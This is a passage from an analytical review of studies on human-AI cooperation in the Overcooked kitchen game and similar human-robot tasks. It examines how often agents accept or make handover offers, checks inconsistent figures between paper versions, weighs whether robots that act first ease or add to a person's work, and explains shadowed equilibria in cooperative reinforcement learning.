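Biswas and colleagues also compare each team with the number of constructive interdependencies that would arise if both players followed the onion-passing strategy, which they describe as the upper limit for an agent that adapts fully. This number is 4.425 for COLE, 6.59 for MEP, and 0 for both HSP and FCP. Two players who follow a fixed strategy should produce the same number of handovers whichever agent is under test, and more than 0 if they make any soup, so the figure seems to depend on how many soups each team actually delivered. MEP's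 2.17 soups, for instance, would need 6.5 onions, which is close to 6.59. If so, the figure is the number of handovers the delivered soups could have involved, which is lower than what a fully cooperative pair could achieve.

### Games with people

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students aged 18 to 31 from their university for the study with people. Five took part in a pilot and 31 in the final study. Twenty-three of the 36 had never played Overcooked. According to the June revision, each participant had a practice round with a scripted partner and then played 16 rounds of 60 seconds, each with a different trained agent, in the Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination layouts.

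The AAAI version contains these averages:

| Agent | Kitchen | Team reward | Constructive interdependencies | Person's triggers left unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | Counter Circuit (optional) | 76.21 | 1.89 | 70.05% |
| COLE | Forced Coordination (required) | 56.87 | 11.37 | 38.34% |
| MEP | Counter Circuit (optional) | 50.00 | 0.92 | 82.39% |
| MEP | Forced Coordination (required) | 44.10 | 8.69 | 39.82% |
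| HSP | Counter Circuit (optional) | 41.11 | 1.38 | 80.85% |
| HSP | Forced Coordination (required) | 60.55 | 12.05 | 40.58% |
| FCP | Counter Circuit (optional) | 22.55 | 0.97 | 98.41% |
| FCP | Forced Coordination (required) | 35.34 | 7.06 | 36.84% |

All four agents, each trained by a different method, left more of the person's triggers unused in Counter Circuit than in Forced Coordination. The difference ranged from about 32 percentage points for COLE to 62 for FCP. This is the study's most dependable finding because it holds across all four training methods.

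The 37% to 41% of onions left untaken in Forced Coordination are a rough baseline. An agent on the pot side of that kitchen can get onions only from its partner, so it has every reason to take them. It probably leaves some because the pots are full, the counter is crowded or the round is ending. Similar things happen in Counter Circuit, so they must explain part of the 70% to 98% left there. The additional 32 to 62 points are a better guide to how many offers the agents passed over because they had another way to get onions. The guide is imperfect, since people may also put onions down for different reasons when they don't have to pass them.

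Some agents could take up most of a person's offers under the right conditions. In a table that appears only in the June revision, Biswas and colleagues give separate figures for the best-scoring team of each type. In Counter Circuit, the COLE agent in the best team left 11.76% of the person's triggers unused, the HSP agent 33.34%, and the FCP agent 80.17%. The figure for MEP, 82.39%, is identical to the average over all MEP games, so it may be a copying error. The COLE agent evidently has the skill to use a person's offers, and perhaps it used so many here because this person offered onions at moments that suited its own routine.

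FCP agents used only 1.59% of people's triggers in Counter Circuit, but their teams averaged 0.97 constructive interdependencies per game. If people had started all of those handovers, each person would have had to put down about 61 objects in a 60-second round. Unless the researchers calculated the two figures from different games, the agents must have started most of the handovers by putting down objects that people then used. This fits the February results, in which FCP agents had the highest trigger share of the four. It also suggests that people accepted FCP agents' offers more readily than the agents accepted theirs.

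The study has no games between two people. Pairs of strangers who can't talk would also miss some of each other's offers, especially if most of the players were new to the game, but nobody knows whether they would leave 20% or 60% unused. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* reports that pairs of people improved from one episode to the next, and attributes this to their gradually developing a shared strategy. A fair test would compare agents with human pairs at the same stage of practice.

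### How often people made offers

Biswas and colleagues say that people frequently tried to start cooperation in these games. In the AAAI version, people's trigger percentages range from 52.22% to 66.82% in Counter Circuit and from 42.92% to 45.28% in Forced Coordination. It is unclear what these are percentages of.

The symbol in the tables refers to total subtasks, so the figures should be trigger shares like those in the February version. But a player has to pick up an object before putting it down, so if both count as subtasks, at most half of a player's subtasks can be putting things on a counter or in a pot. All four figures for Counter Circuit are above 50%. They could be right only if the researchers also counted some pickups as triggers, perhaps because taking an object off the counter makes room for the partner's next one.

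The caption describes the same figures as the percentage of interdependencies that people triggered. If so, the agents triggered the rest, which would be 33% to 48% in Counter Circuit and more than half in Forced Coordination. That would contradict the June statement that agents seldom initiate, because they would be starting a third or more of all attempted handovers.

The figures for Forced Coordination make more sense as shares of subtasks. A person who stands beside the onions and spends the round picking them up and passing them across should have a trigger share slightly below 50%, and the reported shares are 43% to 45%. If people usually had that position, the Forced Coordination games mainly tested whether agents accept objects. They would be little evidence of whether agents offer any, because the layout gave that job to the person.

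The uncertainty about the denominator affects the claim that people frequently made offers. It has less effect on the percentage of triggers that agents left unused, because that is a percentage of the triggers the person made. The number of triggers still depends on which actions count as triggers, and if freeing a space on the counter counts, some of the "offers" that agents left unused were empty spaces.

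### The gap between score and cooperation

The games with people also test whether a team's score indicates how much its members cooperated. Biswas and colleagues found a strong correlation between reward and constructive interdependencies in Forced Coordination (Pearson r = 0.81, p < 0.001) but a weak one in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19). Squaring these values shows that a straight-line relationship between the two measures accounts for about 66% of the variation in either one in Forced Coordination and 4% in Counter Circuit.

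The strong correlation is largely a product of the layout. Each soup in Forced Coordination takes four handovers, and all four agents average between 3.9 and 4.0 constructive interdependencies per soup, so the number of handovers is almost proportional to the score. The correlation of 0.81 is lower than I would expect from this, and Biswas and colleagues don't specify which games they included.

Dividing by the number of soups is more informative in Counter Circuit, because a team that delivers more soups has more opportunities for a handover:

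| Agent | Soups per game with people | Constructive interdependencies per soup |
|---|---|---|
| COLE | 3.8 | 0.50 |
| MEP | 2.5 | 0.37 |
| HSP | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| FCP | 1.1 | 0.86 |

COLE teams delivered more than three times as many soups as FCP teams but had fewer handovers per soup. Even if every handover was an onion, COLE teams passed only one onion in six, and FCP teams fewer than one in three. COLE had the highest score in Counter Circuit and FCP the lowest, but FCP had the most handovers per soup. COLE ranked third on that measure, ahead of only MEP.

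The weak correlation is good evidence that the score is a poor measure of cooperation in Counter Circuit, but it isn't evidence that cooperation fails to raise the score. Most teams had only one or two constructive interdependencies per game. When so few teams cooperate a lot, we would expect a weak correlation whether passing onions was useless or very useful.

Results from the highest-scoring teams weakly suggest that cooperation helps somewhat. In the AAAI version, the best HSP team earned 80 points with 3.5 constructive interdependencies, compared with an average of 1.38 for all HSP teams. The best FCP team earned 60 points with 3.67, compared with an average of 0.97. Both teams also had more handovers per soup than the average team with the same type of agent. The best MEP team did not, and it delivered four soups with 1.285 handovers, so its success came almost entirely from players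 working separately. There is only one top team per agent, so chance could easily explain these differences.

### Self-play and the human proxy

An agent may leave a stranger's onions on the counter because it doesn't understand the stranger's convention. Its own copy follows the same convention, so games in self-play show whether the agent has learned to hand things over at all. The following figures, for Counter Circuit, come from the AAAI version:

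| Agent | Partner | Team reward | Constructive interdependencies | Non-constructive interdependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | Own copy | 120 | 10.23 | 6.58 |
| COLE | Human proxy | 100 | 7.52 | 10.98 |
| MEP | Own copy | 100 | 1.05 | 10.19 |
| MEP | Human proxy | 140 | 1.05 | 12.21 |
| HSP | Own copy | 120 | 1.82 | 12.32 |
| HSP | Human proxy | 160 | 4.5 | 11.32 |
| FCP | Own copy | 60 | 0 | 0 |
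| FCP | Human proxy | 100 | 6.02 | 15.02 |

COLE and HSP agents both earned 120 points, or six soups, when paired with copies of themselves. Of the 18 onions those soups required, the COLE pair may have passed more than half and the HSP pair about a tenth. The FCP pair delivered three soups without either player using anything the other had provided. MEP, HSP and FCP agents passed almost nothing useful even to their own copies, so an unfamiliar partner can't be the whole reason for the lack of handovers in Counter Circuit.

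COLE is an exception. Biswas and colleagues say that non-constructive interdependencies outnumbered constructive ones in every self-play result for Counter Circuit. This is true of MEP and HSP, but COLE had more constructive ones and FCP had none of either kind. COLE agents had evidently learned to pass objects usefully and did so with a familiar partner. They averaged 1.89 constructive interdependencies with people, and having an unfamiliar partner explains the drop much better in their case.

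With the human proxy, all four types of agent had more non-constructive interdependencies than constructive ones. FCP teams had 15 non-constructive interdependencies in a game. Counting every handover as cooperation would make these teams look very cooperative.

The name "human proxy" is misleading for these games. Biswas and colleagues took their simulated partners from *ZSC-Eval*, whose researchers train them by reinforcement learning and without recordings of people. Each partner receives the ordinary game reward r plus a private bonus,

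r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + φ(s, a) · w,

where φ records which of a list of events has just happened in the kitchen, and w contains randomly drawn weights that make some of those events attractive or unattractive to this partner. A companion agent, which receives only the game reward, learns alongside it. The researchers then choose a set of partners that call for different responses, judged by how differently their companions behave. The resulting partners have varied habits, but nobody has taught them to imitate human players.

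A partner with a private bonus for handling onions might put onions on a counter whether or not anybody wants them. In a game with such a partner, a high trigger share would be weak evidence of how often people make offers, and an unused onion would not be a refused offer. HSP agents also have an advantage with these partners because they trained with partners that had similar random private rewards. *ZSC-Eval* warns that tests become less reliable when the training and test partners come from identical methods. HSP agents scored highest of the four with the proxy in Counter Circuit, but they came third with people.

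### Figures that differ between versions

Several numbers changed between the June revision and the AAAI version:

| Quantity | June 2025 | AAAI 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Games with the scripted partner | 20 | 50 |
| Scripted partner's trigger percentage with COLE | 38.5% | 58.5% |
| Scripted partner's trigger percentage with HSP | 28.57% | 58.57% |
| Scripted partner's trigger percentage with FCP | 21.79% | 41.79% |
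| People's trigger percentage with FCP, Counter Circuit | 48.30% | 58.30% |
| Non-constructive interdependencies, COLE with people, Counter Circuit | 3.29 | 6.29 |
| Constructive interdependencies, best COLE team with people, Counter Circuit | 8.0 | 3.79 |

In five of these rows, only the first digit of the result differs between the two versions, though new games would normally change the later digits too. The team rewards with the scripted partner are identical in both, although the stated number of games rose from 20 to 50. Biswas and colleagues don't explain the changes.

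MEP's average reward of 43.33 doesn't fit either number of games, 50 or 20. If every soup earns 20 points, the average over 50 games must be a multiple of 0.4, and the average over 20 games must be a whole number. An average of 43.33 would require 6 games or a multiple of 6. The other averages for MEP, HSP and FCP with this partner are also multiples of one sixth, while those for COLE are multiples of one fifth, so the test may have involved as few as five or six games per agent. That would be enough to show that an agent ignores nearly everything its partner offers, but not to distinguish a rate of 76% from one of 89%.

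It is unclear whether the figures for self-play and for the human proxy are best-team results or averages. Biswas and colleagues present them as the results of the best team for each agent in the June revision, but as averages in the AAAI version. The rewards are all multiples of 20, as they would be for single games, but a count of 7.52 constructive interdependencies cannot come from a single game. In both kitchens, MEP's constructive counts are also the same with its own copy as with the proxy, although the other results differ. If the figures are for the best teams, typical teams presumably scored lower, and comparing these figures with the averages for people is unfair to people.

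None of the changes affects the main result about responses. The percentages of triggers that agents left unused, both with the scripted partner and with people, are the same in the June and AAAI versions. The differences between agents are also too large for small errors to reverse the contrast between the two kitchens. The trigger percentages are less reliable, and any claim about who makes the offers depends on them.

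### Evidence from other researchers

No other group seems to have repeated these counts, and later studies with people mostly measure something else. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* provides independent records of people playing Overcooked with an agent, but it analyses who delivered the dishes, not who put an onion down for whom. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 73 people each played six episodes, one with each method under test, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. They then rated whether the agent had adapted to them, which measures perceived responsiveness rather than the number of offers.

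*NestRL* bears more directly on initiative, since its baseline agents seldom committed to a salad before their partners did. But an agent can choose a recipe late and still pass many ingredients, so this result doesn't confirm the claim that agents seldom make offers.

The missing numbers should be fairly easy to obtain. Biswas and colleagues have released their code, and their algorithm lists each player's triggers separately. Running the algorithm on the games that agents played with people would show how many offers the agents made per round and how many the people accepted. Recordings of two people playing in the same kitchens, such as those Carroll and colleagues made in 2019, could provide the human baseline.

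## What falls to the human partner, and whether people mind

An agent that ignores most of a person's offers can still be useful, since it may cook the soup by itself. Whether the person is better off depends on which work the agent does and which it leaves to them.

### Doing the work and arranging it

The task burden is the work of the task itself, which in Overcooked means fetching onions, filling pots and carrying dishes. The coordination burden is the work of proposing, signalling and adjusting a joint plan. A person does a lot of coordination work but very little task work when they put an onion on the middle counter, watch to see if the agent takes it, and then walk round to collect it.

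An agent can reduce a person's share of the work without making coordination easier. If it makes every soup alone, the person has almost no cooking to do, but anyone who wants to contribute still has to learn the agent's routine and find a job that doesn't get in its way. An agent that told the person what to do at every moment would make coordination easier without reducing the person's cooking.

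Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, give a formula that helps to separate the two. They compare what a person does when a robot is present with what the same person would have done without it. Leaving out the robot's own running costs, which are usually small, the change in cost is

ΔC = C(with the robot) − C(without the robot),

where C adds up the cost of all the person's actions. Besides physical effort, Patel and Chernova list the overhead of dealing with the robot and the disturbance when it gets in the way. C therefore has a task part and a coordination part. Suppose that cooking alone costs a person 20 units of effort. With an agent, the person's share of the cooking costs only 8 units, but watching the agent and adjusting to it costs 14. The agent has done more than half the cooking, and the person is 2 units worse off.

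The Overcooked reward reflects neither how much work falls to the human partner nor whether they mind it. A soup earns 20 points no matter how much the person had to do or figure out to get it delivered. Patel and Chernova consider such burdens hard to quantify because they vary between people and situations. Most experiments assess them indirectly, through people's behaviour, ratings or choice of partner.

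### An agent that can cook alone

*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* describes a study in which the agent relieved its human partner of much of the work. People recruited online each played 20 episodes in Cramped Room, a small kitchen layout where one player can do everything, either with a self-play agent or with another person. The analysis covers 23 people who played with the agent and 18 human pairs.

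Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 dishes per episode, considerably more than a person paired with the agent. The mixed teams' scores did not change significantly over the 20 episodes, while the human pairs improved steadily. The researchers attribute this difference to the agent's ability to do most of the work unaided, which hid whatever the people were learning.

People delivered a growing share of the dishes as the episodes went on, but the team's total stayed roughly flat. The extra dishes people delivered were therefore mostly ones the agent would otherwise have delivered.

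The agent had finished learning before the study began, so the shift must have started with the people. They may have been doing coordination work by finding a role that fitted the agent's routine, which they couldn't change. More simply, they may have become faster with the keys and started reaching the finished soup before the agent did. They may also have preferred delivering because it visibly scores and they earned a bonus of three cents per dish. Without a measure of effort, the delivery record can't show whether people found the adjustment tiring, easy or enjoyable.

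The researchers excluded people who were inactive at least 97.5% of the time or who left the web page for most of an episode. This removed six of the 29 people who played with the agent and two of the 20 human pairs. Some of those six may have stopped playing because they noticed that the agent could cook without them. If so, the researchers discarded a sensible response to a partner that needs no help as poor data.

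### Herding with three kinds of partner

If people have to compensate for an agent with unusual habits, their behaviour should depend on which agent they get. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies*, bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with a herding game. A person and an agent drove three to five virtual cows into a circle in the middle of a field. Each cow stood still until a herder came within ten metres, then moved away, so the herder had to get behind it to push it towards the circle.

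The 62 students in the analysis each played with one of three agents. All three moved in the same way and differed only in how they chose the next cow:

- The rule-based agent (22 people) followed rules derived from human play, such as preferring the cow at the smallest angle from its own position as seen from the circle, and leaving cows near the partner to the partner.
- The self-play agent (20 people) learned by reinforcement learning with other learning agents.
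- The human-sensitive agent (20 people) learned by the same method, but with the rule-based agent as its partner, standing in for a person.

The researchers then compared each player with people who had herded the same cows in human pairs. One score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely a player's sequence of cows matched the sequences those people chose. Another measures how much of the player's path ran through parts of the field that they often crossed. The differences between the groups were as follows, with the first column of each pair covering only the trials with five cows:

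| Comparison | Agents' choices | Agents' paths | Human partners' choices | Human partners' paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based above human-sensitive | 0.029 | 0.069 | 0.052 | Not significant |
| Rule-based above self-play | 0.060 | 0.118 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Human-sensitive above self-play | 0.031 | 0.049 | Not significant | Not significant |

As expected, the rule-based agent behaved most like a person and the self-play agent least, though the agents' choices differed less with three or four cows. The choices of their human partners hardly differed. With three or four cows, people's choices were equally typical of human pairs whichever agent they played with. With five, people who played with the human-sensitive agent made less typical choices than those who played with the rule-based agent, while those who played with the self-play agent did not differ significantly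 from either group.

bin Kamruddin and colleagues suggest that people with the self-play agent may have compensated for its odd choices, and that people with the human-sensitive agent may have deferred to a partner they thought highly capable. They call this speculative. An equally good explanation for the self-play group is that people herded as they normally would and paid little attention to their partner. Compensation and indifference would both produce typical human behaviour, but only compensation is extra work.

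The experiment therefore shows that the agents behaved differently, but it doesn't establish an extra burden on people, because the researchers didn't measure workload and their analysis doesn't compare how long the teams took. The score for choices also depends on the length of the trial. It divides the mismatch between two records by the product of their lengths, so a slower trial tends to look more human even if the player chooses cows in the same order.

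### What players said about their partners

Biswas and colleagues had participants rate six statements after each round of Overcooked, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" averaged 3.33 and "My partner attempted to work with me" averaged 3.31, both significantly above neutral (p = 0.003 and p = 0.006). The agents in that kitchen had left between 70% and 98% of people's offers unused.

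Although the averages are near 3, many people must have agreed clearly and many others disagreed clearly. With 169 ratings, the test results imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 for each statement, which is about what it would be if all five answers were equally common. The tests treat the ratings as independent, but the same people rated several rounds, so the evidence that the averages are above neutral is weaker than the p-values suggest.

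People may not have noticed that the agent was ignoring them. Most had never played Overcooked, and they had no rounds with a human partner for comparison. A player who puts down an onion and hurries off for the next one may not see what happens to the first. If soups keep arriving, the player can easily credit the partner with teamwork. All six questionnaire statements were also worded positively, and some people tend to agree with any statement they are given.

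On the other reading, the agents cooperated in ways that people noticed but the measure did not capture. An agent may step aside in the corridor, or fill the second pot because the person is busy with the first. Neither action hands anything to the person, but the person could reasonably feel that the agent was responding to them.

Biswas and colleagues trust the game records more than the ratings, and conclude that a favourable impression doesn't show that a team cooperated. They add that some participants preferred to work independently. A person who never tried to cooperate can't give a good answer to the question about responsiveness. The questionnaire also asked people whether they had tried to work with their partner, so the researchers could have limited the comparison to rounds in which the person said yes.

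One result suggests that people notice some of the difference. In one comparison, 24 people rated the agents as more responsive in Forced Coordination, where the agents accepted far more offers, than in Counter Circuit (p = 0.035 for the ratings). But in Forced Coordination people could also see that every soup depended on both players, which might raise the rating by itself. A better test would compare the ratings with the share of offers accepted in each round. That share would reflect something people care about if they gave higher ratings when the agent took more of their onions, but would miss what matters to them if the ratings followed the score or the number of collisions instead.

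### The case for letting people lead

Some people may not mind making the first move. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), McDonald and Gonzalez, who also ran the CoGrid study, let players control an Overcooked agent. They trained the agent with extra private rewards for three actions: putting an onion in the pot, putting soup in a dish, and delivering it. A weight for each action determined whether the agent gained or lost reward for it, as with the simulated partners in *ZSC-Eval*. The weights varied at random during training, and the agent could see them, so it learned a different style of play for each combination. Players could then change its behaviour by setting a weight to "encourage" (+1), "neutral" (0) or "discourage" (−1).

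In the main experiment, 116 people played with three versions of this agent. They chose the controllable version's settings before the round, could see but not change the fixed version's settings, and could neither see nor change the hidden version's. In each of two kitchens, they played three rounds with each version and then chose a partner for a tenth round.

After allowing for the score, people found both versions with visible settings, fixed and controllable, more predictable than the one with hidden settings, with no significant difference between the two. But they rated only the controllable version significantly more effective and enjoyable than the hidden one. They rated it 0.94 points higher than the fixed version for effectiveness and 0.83 higher for enjoyment on a 21-point scale. These gains are modest, about the same as the rating increase associated with one and a half extra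 dishes. People also chose the controllable partner most often for the final round.

In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage the agent to do one job and discourage it from doing the other, even though other settings scored as well or better and they earned a bonus for every dish. An agent with a single job is easy to plan around, so these players may have accepted a slightly lower score for more predictability and less coordination work.

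Setting two controls before a round takes much less effort than offering onions throughout one, so the experiment doesn't show that people enjoy constant prompting. People found a partner more effective and enjoyable the more closely they thought it had followed its settings, and this link was about 30% stronger when they had chosen the settings themselves. All these ratings came from the same short survey, so a generally good round may have raised them together. Still, they suggest that people mind more when a partner doesn't follow settings they chose themselves, which is closer to the position of someone who offers onions that the agent leaves on the counter.

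Interruption is another reason to let people lead. Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026), in *When May I Help You?*, put 28 pairs of people in an escape room with a talking humanoid robot. For half the pairs, the robot spoke only to give scheduled hints or to answer when someone said its name. For the other half, it responded to everything anyone said and, after 90 seconds of silence, asked whether it could help.

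The second robot averaged 98 interactions with each pair, compared with 29 for the first. Part of this difference comes from the design, because any remark between the two people counted as a remark to the robot. Thirteen of the 14 pairs with the quieter robot solved the room, compared with ten of the 14 with the talkative one. Vitry and colleagues report this as a near-significant trend (p = 0.077), but that figure matches a test that treats the 56 people as independent, even though the members of a pair succeed or fail together. The same test on the 28 pairs gives p = 0.33, which is very weak evidence that the robot's initiative did any harm.

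People's ratings of the two robots did not differ significantly overall, but those with experience of language models solved the early puzzles faster with the quieter robot. The talkative robot ran on GPT-4o, an old language model by late 2026, and responded to every remark. A robot that was better at judging when to speak might interrupt less.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies with human participants and expect agents to take on more leadership and coordination. But they argue that people must keep the final say in fields such as healthcare and aviation, because letting an AI system act alone raises ethical and legal problems. An agent could still make the first suggestion under that arrangement. The argument has little force in a kitchen game, where a bad decision wastes a few seconds.

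### The case for agents that act first

When people can compare robots that wait with robots that act, most of them choose the ones that act. Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues (2016), in *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, had 18 people arrange objects on a tray with a two-armed robot. Each person worked with it in three modes:

- In the human-initiated mode, the robot acted only when the person said, "Robot, can you help me?"
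- In the reactive mode, it acted when it detected a delay that suggested the person needed help.
- In the proactive mode, it acted whenever there was something useful it could do without interfering.

Thirteen people (72%) ranked the proactive mode first, four the human-initiated mode and one the reactive mode. Twelve chose the robot when asked separately who should take the initiative. People spent the most time idle when they had to ask for help, and both tasks took longer than with the proactive robot.

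In the human-initiated mode, people used their control to give the robot about half the work, which is roughly what the proactive robot did unasked. The proactive robot therefore gave them a division of labour they already wanted without their having to arrange it, but their ratings of the two modes did not differ significantly. They clearly disliked the reactive robot, which decided for itself when to act and then did close to the minimum that the task required, and they preferred having to ask for help. Fourteen people ranked the reactive robot last, and some called it "lazy" or "hesitant".

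The robot was much slower than the people, who also had to log every step on a tablet so the robot could keep track. Both could affect how much people valued its help. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up study without the logging, again with 18 people. Participants memorised a colour pattern for 30 seconds and then built a seven-layer tower of toy bricks from memory. One brick in each layer was on the far side of the table, so they had to stand up to get it.

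Each person did this three times: alone, with a small wheeled robot that helped on request, and with a proactive version of the same robot that fetched bricks and pointed out mistakes unasked. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which participants believed to be autonomous. Twelve people (67%) preferred the proactive version, five (28%) preferred to ask for help, and one preferred to work alone. Those five gave control as their reason. On average, though, people felt about as much in control with the proactive robot (6.0 out of 7) as with the one that waited (6.2).

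People finished fastest when they worked alone. They took about equally long with a robot that brought bricks unasked and one that waited to be asked. But they found fetching the bricks themselves more physically demanding, rating it 3.2 out of 7, compared with 1.6 when the robot brought them unasked. They evidently thought the saved effort was worth the extra time, so measuring only speed would have made the help look like a loss. Most people asked the waiting robot for a brick at least five times, and only one person asked the proactive robot for anything.

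The study also gives reason for caution about people's impressions of a team. Participants working alone thought they had made 12 errors in total but had made six. With the robot that waited for requests, they thought they had made six errors but had made ten. A helpful partner seems to have made them too confident about how well the work was going, and the Overcooked players may have made a similar mistake about their agents.

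Asking for help can itself be unpleasant. *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025) found that hesitating to ask hurt people's performance and their experience of the task. With a human helper, 14 of the 20 participants still preferred to ask, and six preferred to receive help unprompted. With a robot helper, 11 liked the idea of asking and 11 liked the idea of unprompted help, so at least two liked both. Six participants warned that help can be annoying if it comes too soon, and that an expert might want the robot to wait longer.

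*Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2023) reports a computer-based experiment in which people chose goals in a two-dimensional environment that they shared with a naive, a reactive or a proactive robot. They hesitated less and performed better with the proactive robot than with the reactive one, but felt that they changed their own goals less with the reactive robot. They performed best with the naive robot, even though they thought it considered their goals least and felt that they had to change those goals to suit it. A partner that does not adapt can make a team efficient by leaving all the adjustment to the person, as the self-play agents did in Coordination Ring.

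The preference for robots that act first seems fairly consistent, but the evidence comes from small groups in short sessions with unfamiliar robots. These robots also helped when asked, so people were choosing between making requests that worked and not having to make them. About a quarter still preferred to ask. Someone playing Counter Circuit with an agent that takes one onion in five has worse options, because leading takes effort without giving them much control.

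### When the agent's first move is wrong

An agent that acts first can also create work for the person. Patel and Chernova distinguish situations by how much the robot knows. In the simplest, it knows the person's goal and how the person will pursue it. In collaborative assistance, it knows the goal but not the person's strategy. In unprompted assistance, it knows neither. Overcooked resembles collaborative assistance, since both players want to deliver soup and the agent only has to work out how its partner plans to do it.

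Patel and Chernova tested the hardest case in a simulation of three households, with no real users. The simulated person followed a daily routine of moving objects, and the robot tried to move them first. The person skipped any action the robot had already done correctly. When the robot was wrong, a language model playing the person could accept the new position, put the object back or move it somewhere else. The researchers counted the actions the person saved, minus those used to undo the robot's work, as a percentage of the normal routine. They separately counted actions the robot had made harder, for example by leaving a bowl in an unexpected place.

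The paper's own method, GAP, saved the person 17.7% of their usual actions and made 11.7% of them harder. A robot that knew the person's future actions would have saved 44.4%. An earlier method, STREAK, scored −159.9%, meaning the person had to take more than twice as many actions as with no robot. These figures treat every action as equally demanding and leave out the effort of monitoring the robot, so they cover only part of the coordination burden.

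STREAK looked good in the usual kind of test, which compares a robot's actions with a fixed record of what a person did. It scored 0.68 there on a combined measure of correct and missed actions, where 1 is perfect, but 0.002 with the simulated person who reacted to it. Each wrong move changed the household, which led the robot to make more mistakes.

Mistaken offers in Overcooked should do much less harm. If an agent puts an onion on the middle counter and the person doesn't want it, the person can leave it there. The agent loses a few seconds, and the onion takes up counter space until somebody uses it. A wrong guess about which soup to make would do more harm, because neither player can take an onion back out of the pot.

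## Why training on a shared reward can discourage cooperation

Both players in Overcooked receive the full reward for every soup, so an agent has no selfish reason to work alone. Yet three of the four types of agent that Biswas and colleagues tested passed almost nothing useful in Counter Circuit, even to their own copies. The usual explanation runs as follows:

1. Where cooperation is optional, a player can earn a good score alone.
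2. Putting an onion down for a partner raises the score only if the partner uses it. Otherwise it wastes time.
3. Early in training, both players act almost at random, and a random partner seldom picks up the onion, carries it to a pot and puts it in.
4. The learner therefore earns more by working alone, and makes fewer and fewer offers.
5. Self-play repeats this process for each member of the partner population. The final agent then trains with partners that rarely accept offers, and learns the same habit.

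In the AAAI version of their paper, Biswas and colleagues name this kind of trap, a "shadowed equilibrium", as the root cause of the low cooperation they found, but they don't test the claim.

### When an offer pays

Suppose that working alone earns the team 3 points, a completed pass earns 5, and an unanswered offer earns 1. If the partner accepts with probability p, an offer is worth on average

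5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p.

Making an offer is worth more than the 3 points the agent gets without one only if the partner accepts more than half of offers. With a half-trained partner that accepts 10% of them, an offer is worth 1.4 points, so the agent stops making them. With a person who accepts 80%, an offer would be worth 4.2 points. The agent then loses 1.2 points at every opportunity, but it can't find this out because it no longer makes offers.

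When one player stops leaving onions on the counter, the other gets no practice in using them, so p stays low. Each player's choice is sensible given what the other does, but both would earn more reward if they changed together.

More generally, if S is the payoff for working alone, C for a completed pass and U for an unanswered offer, an offer pays when p is greater than

(S − U) / (C − U).

The result depends heavily on the payoffs:

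| Case | S | C | U | Acceptance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| An unanswered offer costs very little | 3 | 5 | 2.8 | 9% |
| Passing hardly helps | 3 | 3.2 | 1 | 91% |
| Neither player can score alone | 0 | 5 | 0 | Anything above 0% |

In Forced Coordination, neither player can score alone, so an offer is worth making no matter how rarely the partner responds. This fits the much higher number of handovers in that kitchen. But the argument is weaker for Counter Circuit, where a player may lose only a few seconds when an offer goes unanswered.

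### Shadowed equilibria

The idea comes from research on Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the reward that each action will bring. Fulda and Ventura (2007), in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, point out that two agents learning together receive rewards that depend on both players' actions, while each keeps estimates only for its own. The estimate for an action aᵢ is therefore an average over everything the partner might do at the same time,

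Q(aᵢ) = Σ p(a | aᵢ) Q(a),

where a is a joint action, meaning one action for each player. In the kitchen example, the estimate for "offer" mixes the 5s with the 1s, and the learner can't tell that the difference came from its partner.

Fulda and Ventura call the result action shadowing. An individual action shadows a joint action if it is the learner's best choice given how the partner behaves, but every outcome it can lead to is worse than that of the joint action. Working alone fits this definition when p is 0.1, because it is then the better choice but can never earn 5. The lever game from Hu and colleagues' study illustrates a separate problem that Fulda and Ventura call equilibrium selection, in which several joint actions are equally good and the players may pick different ones.

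Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, use the term "shadowed equilibrium" and give it a stricter definition. An equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. It is shadowed if a player who departs from it alone can end up with less than any lone departure from some other pair of policies would bring. Their example is the climbing game, in which both players receive the number shown:

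| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Learner plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Learner plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If the partner chooses at random, a is worth −6.33 on average, b is worth −5.67 and c is worth 1.67. Both learners therefore tend to choose c, although the best outcome requires both to play a. From there, one player can raise the shared reward to 6 by switching to b, and the other can then raise it to 7 by doing the same. They stay at b because a player who tries a alone gives both −30.

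The kitchen example doesn't meet this stricter definition. When each player has only two options, a player who departs alone from either equilibrium faces the same two possible outcomes, so neither equilibrium is riskier to leave than the other. A shadowed equilibrium in Matignon and colleagues' sense needs more options, and the real game has many. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) gives a simple example in which players earn 10 points if both choose the ambitious action, 5 if both choose the modest one, and 1 if they differ. Once a pair has settled on the modest action, a player who tries the ambitious one alone earns only 1. The game also includes many distractor actions. Without them, a random partner would make the ambitious action worth 5.5 on average and the modest one 3, so the learners would find the better pair easily. Overcooked is closer to the version with distractors,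 because a completed pass takes a long run of correct moves by two players.

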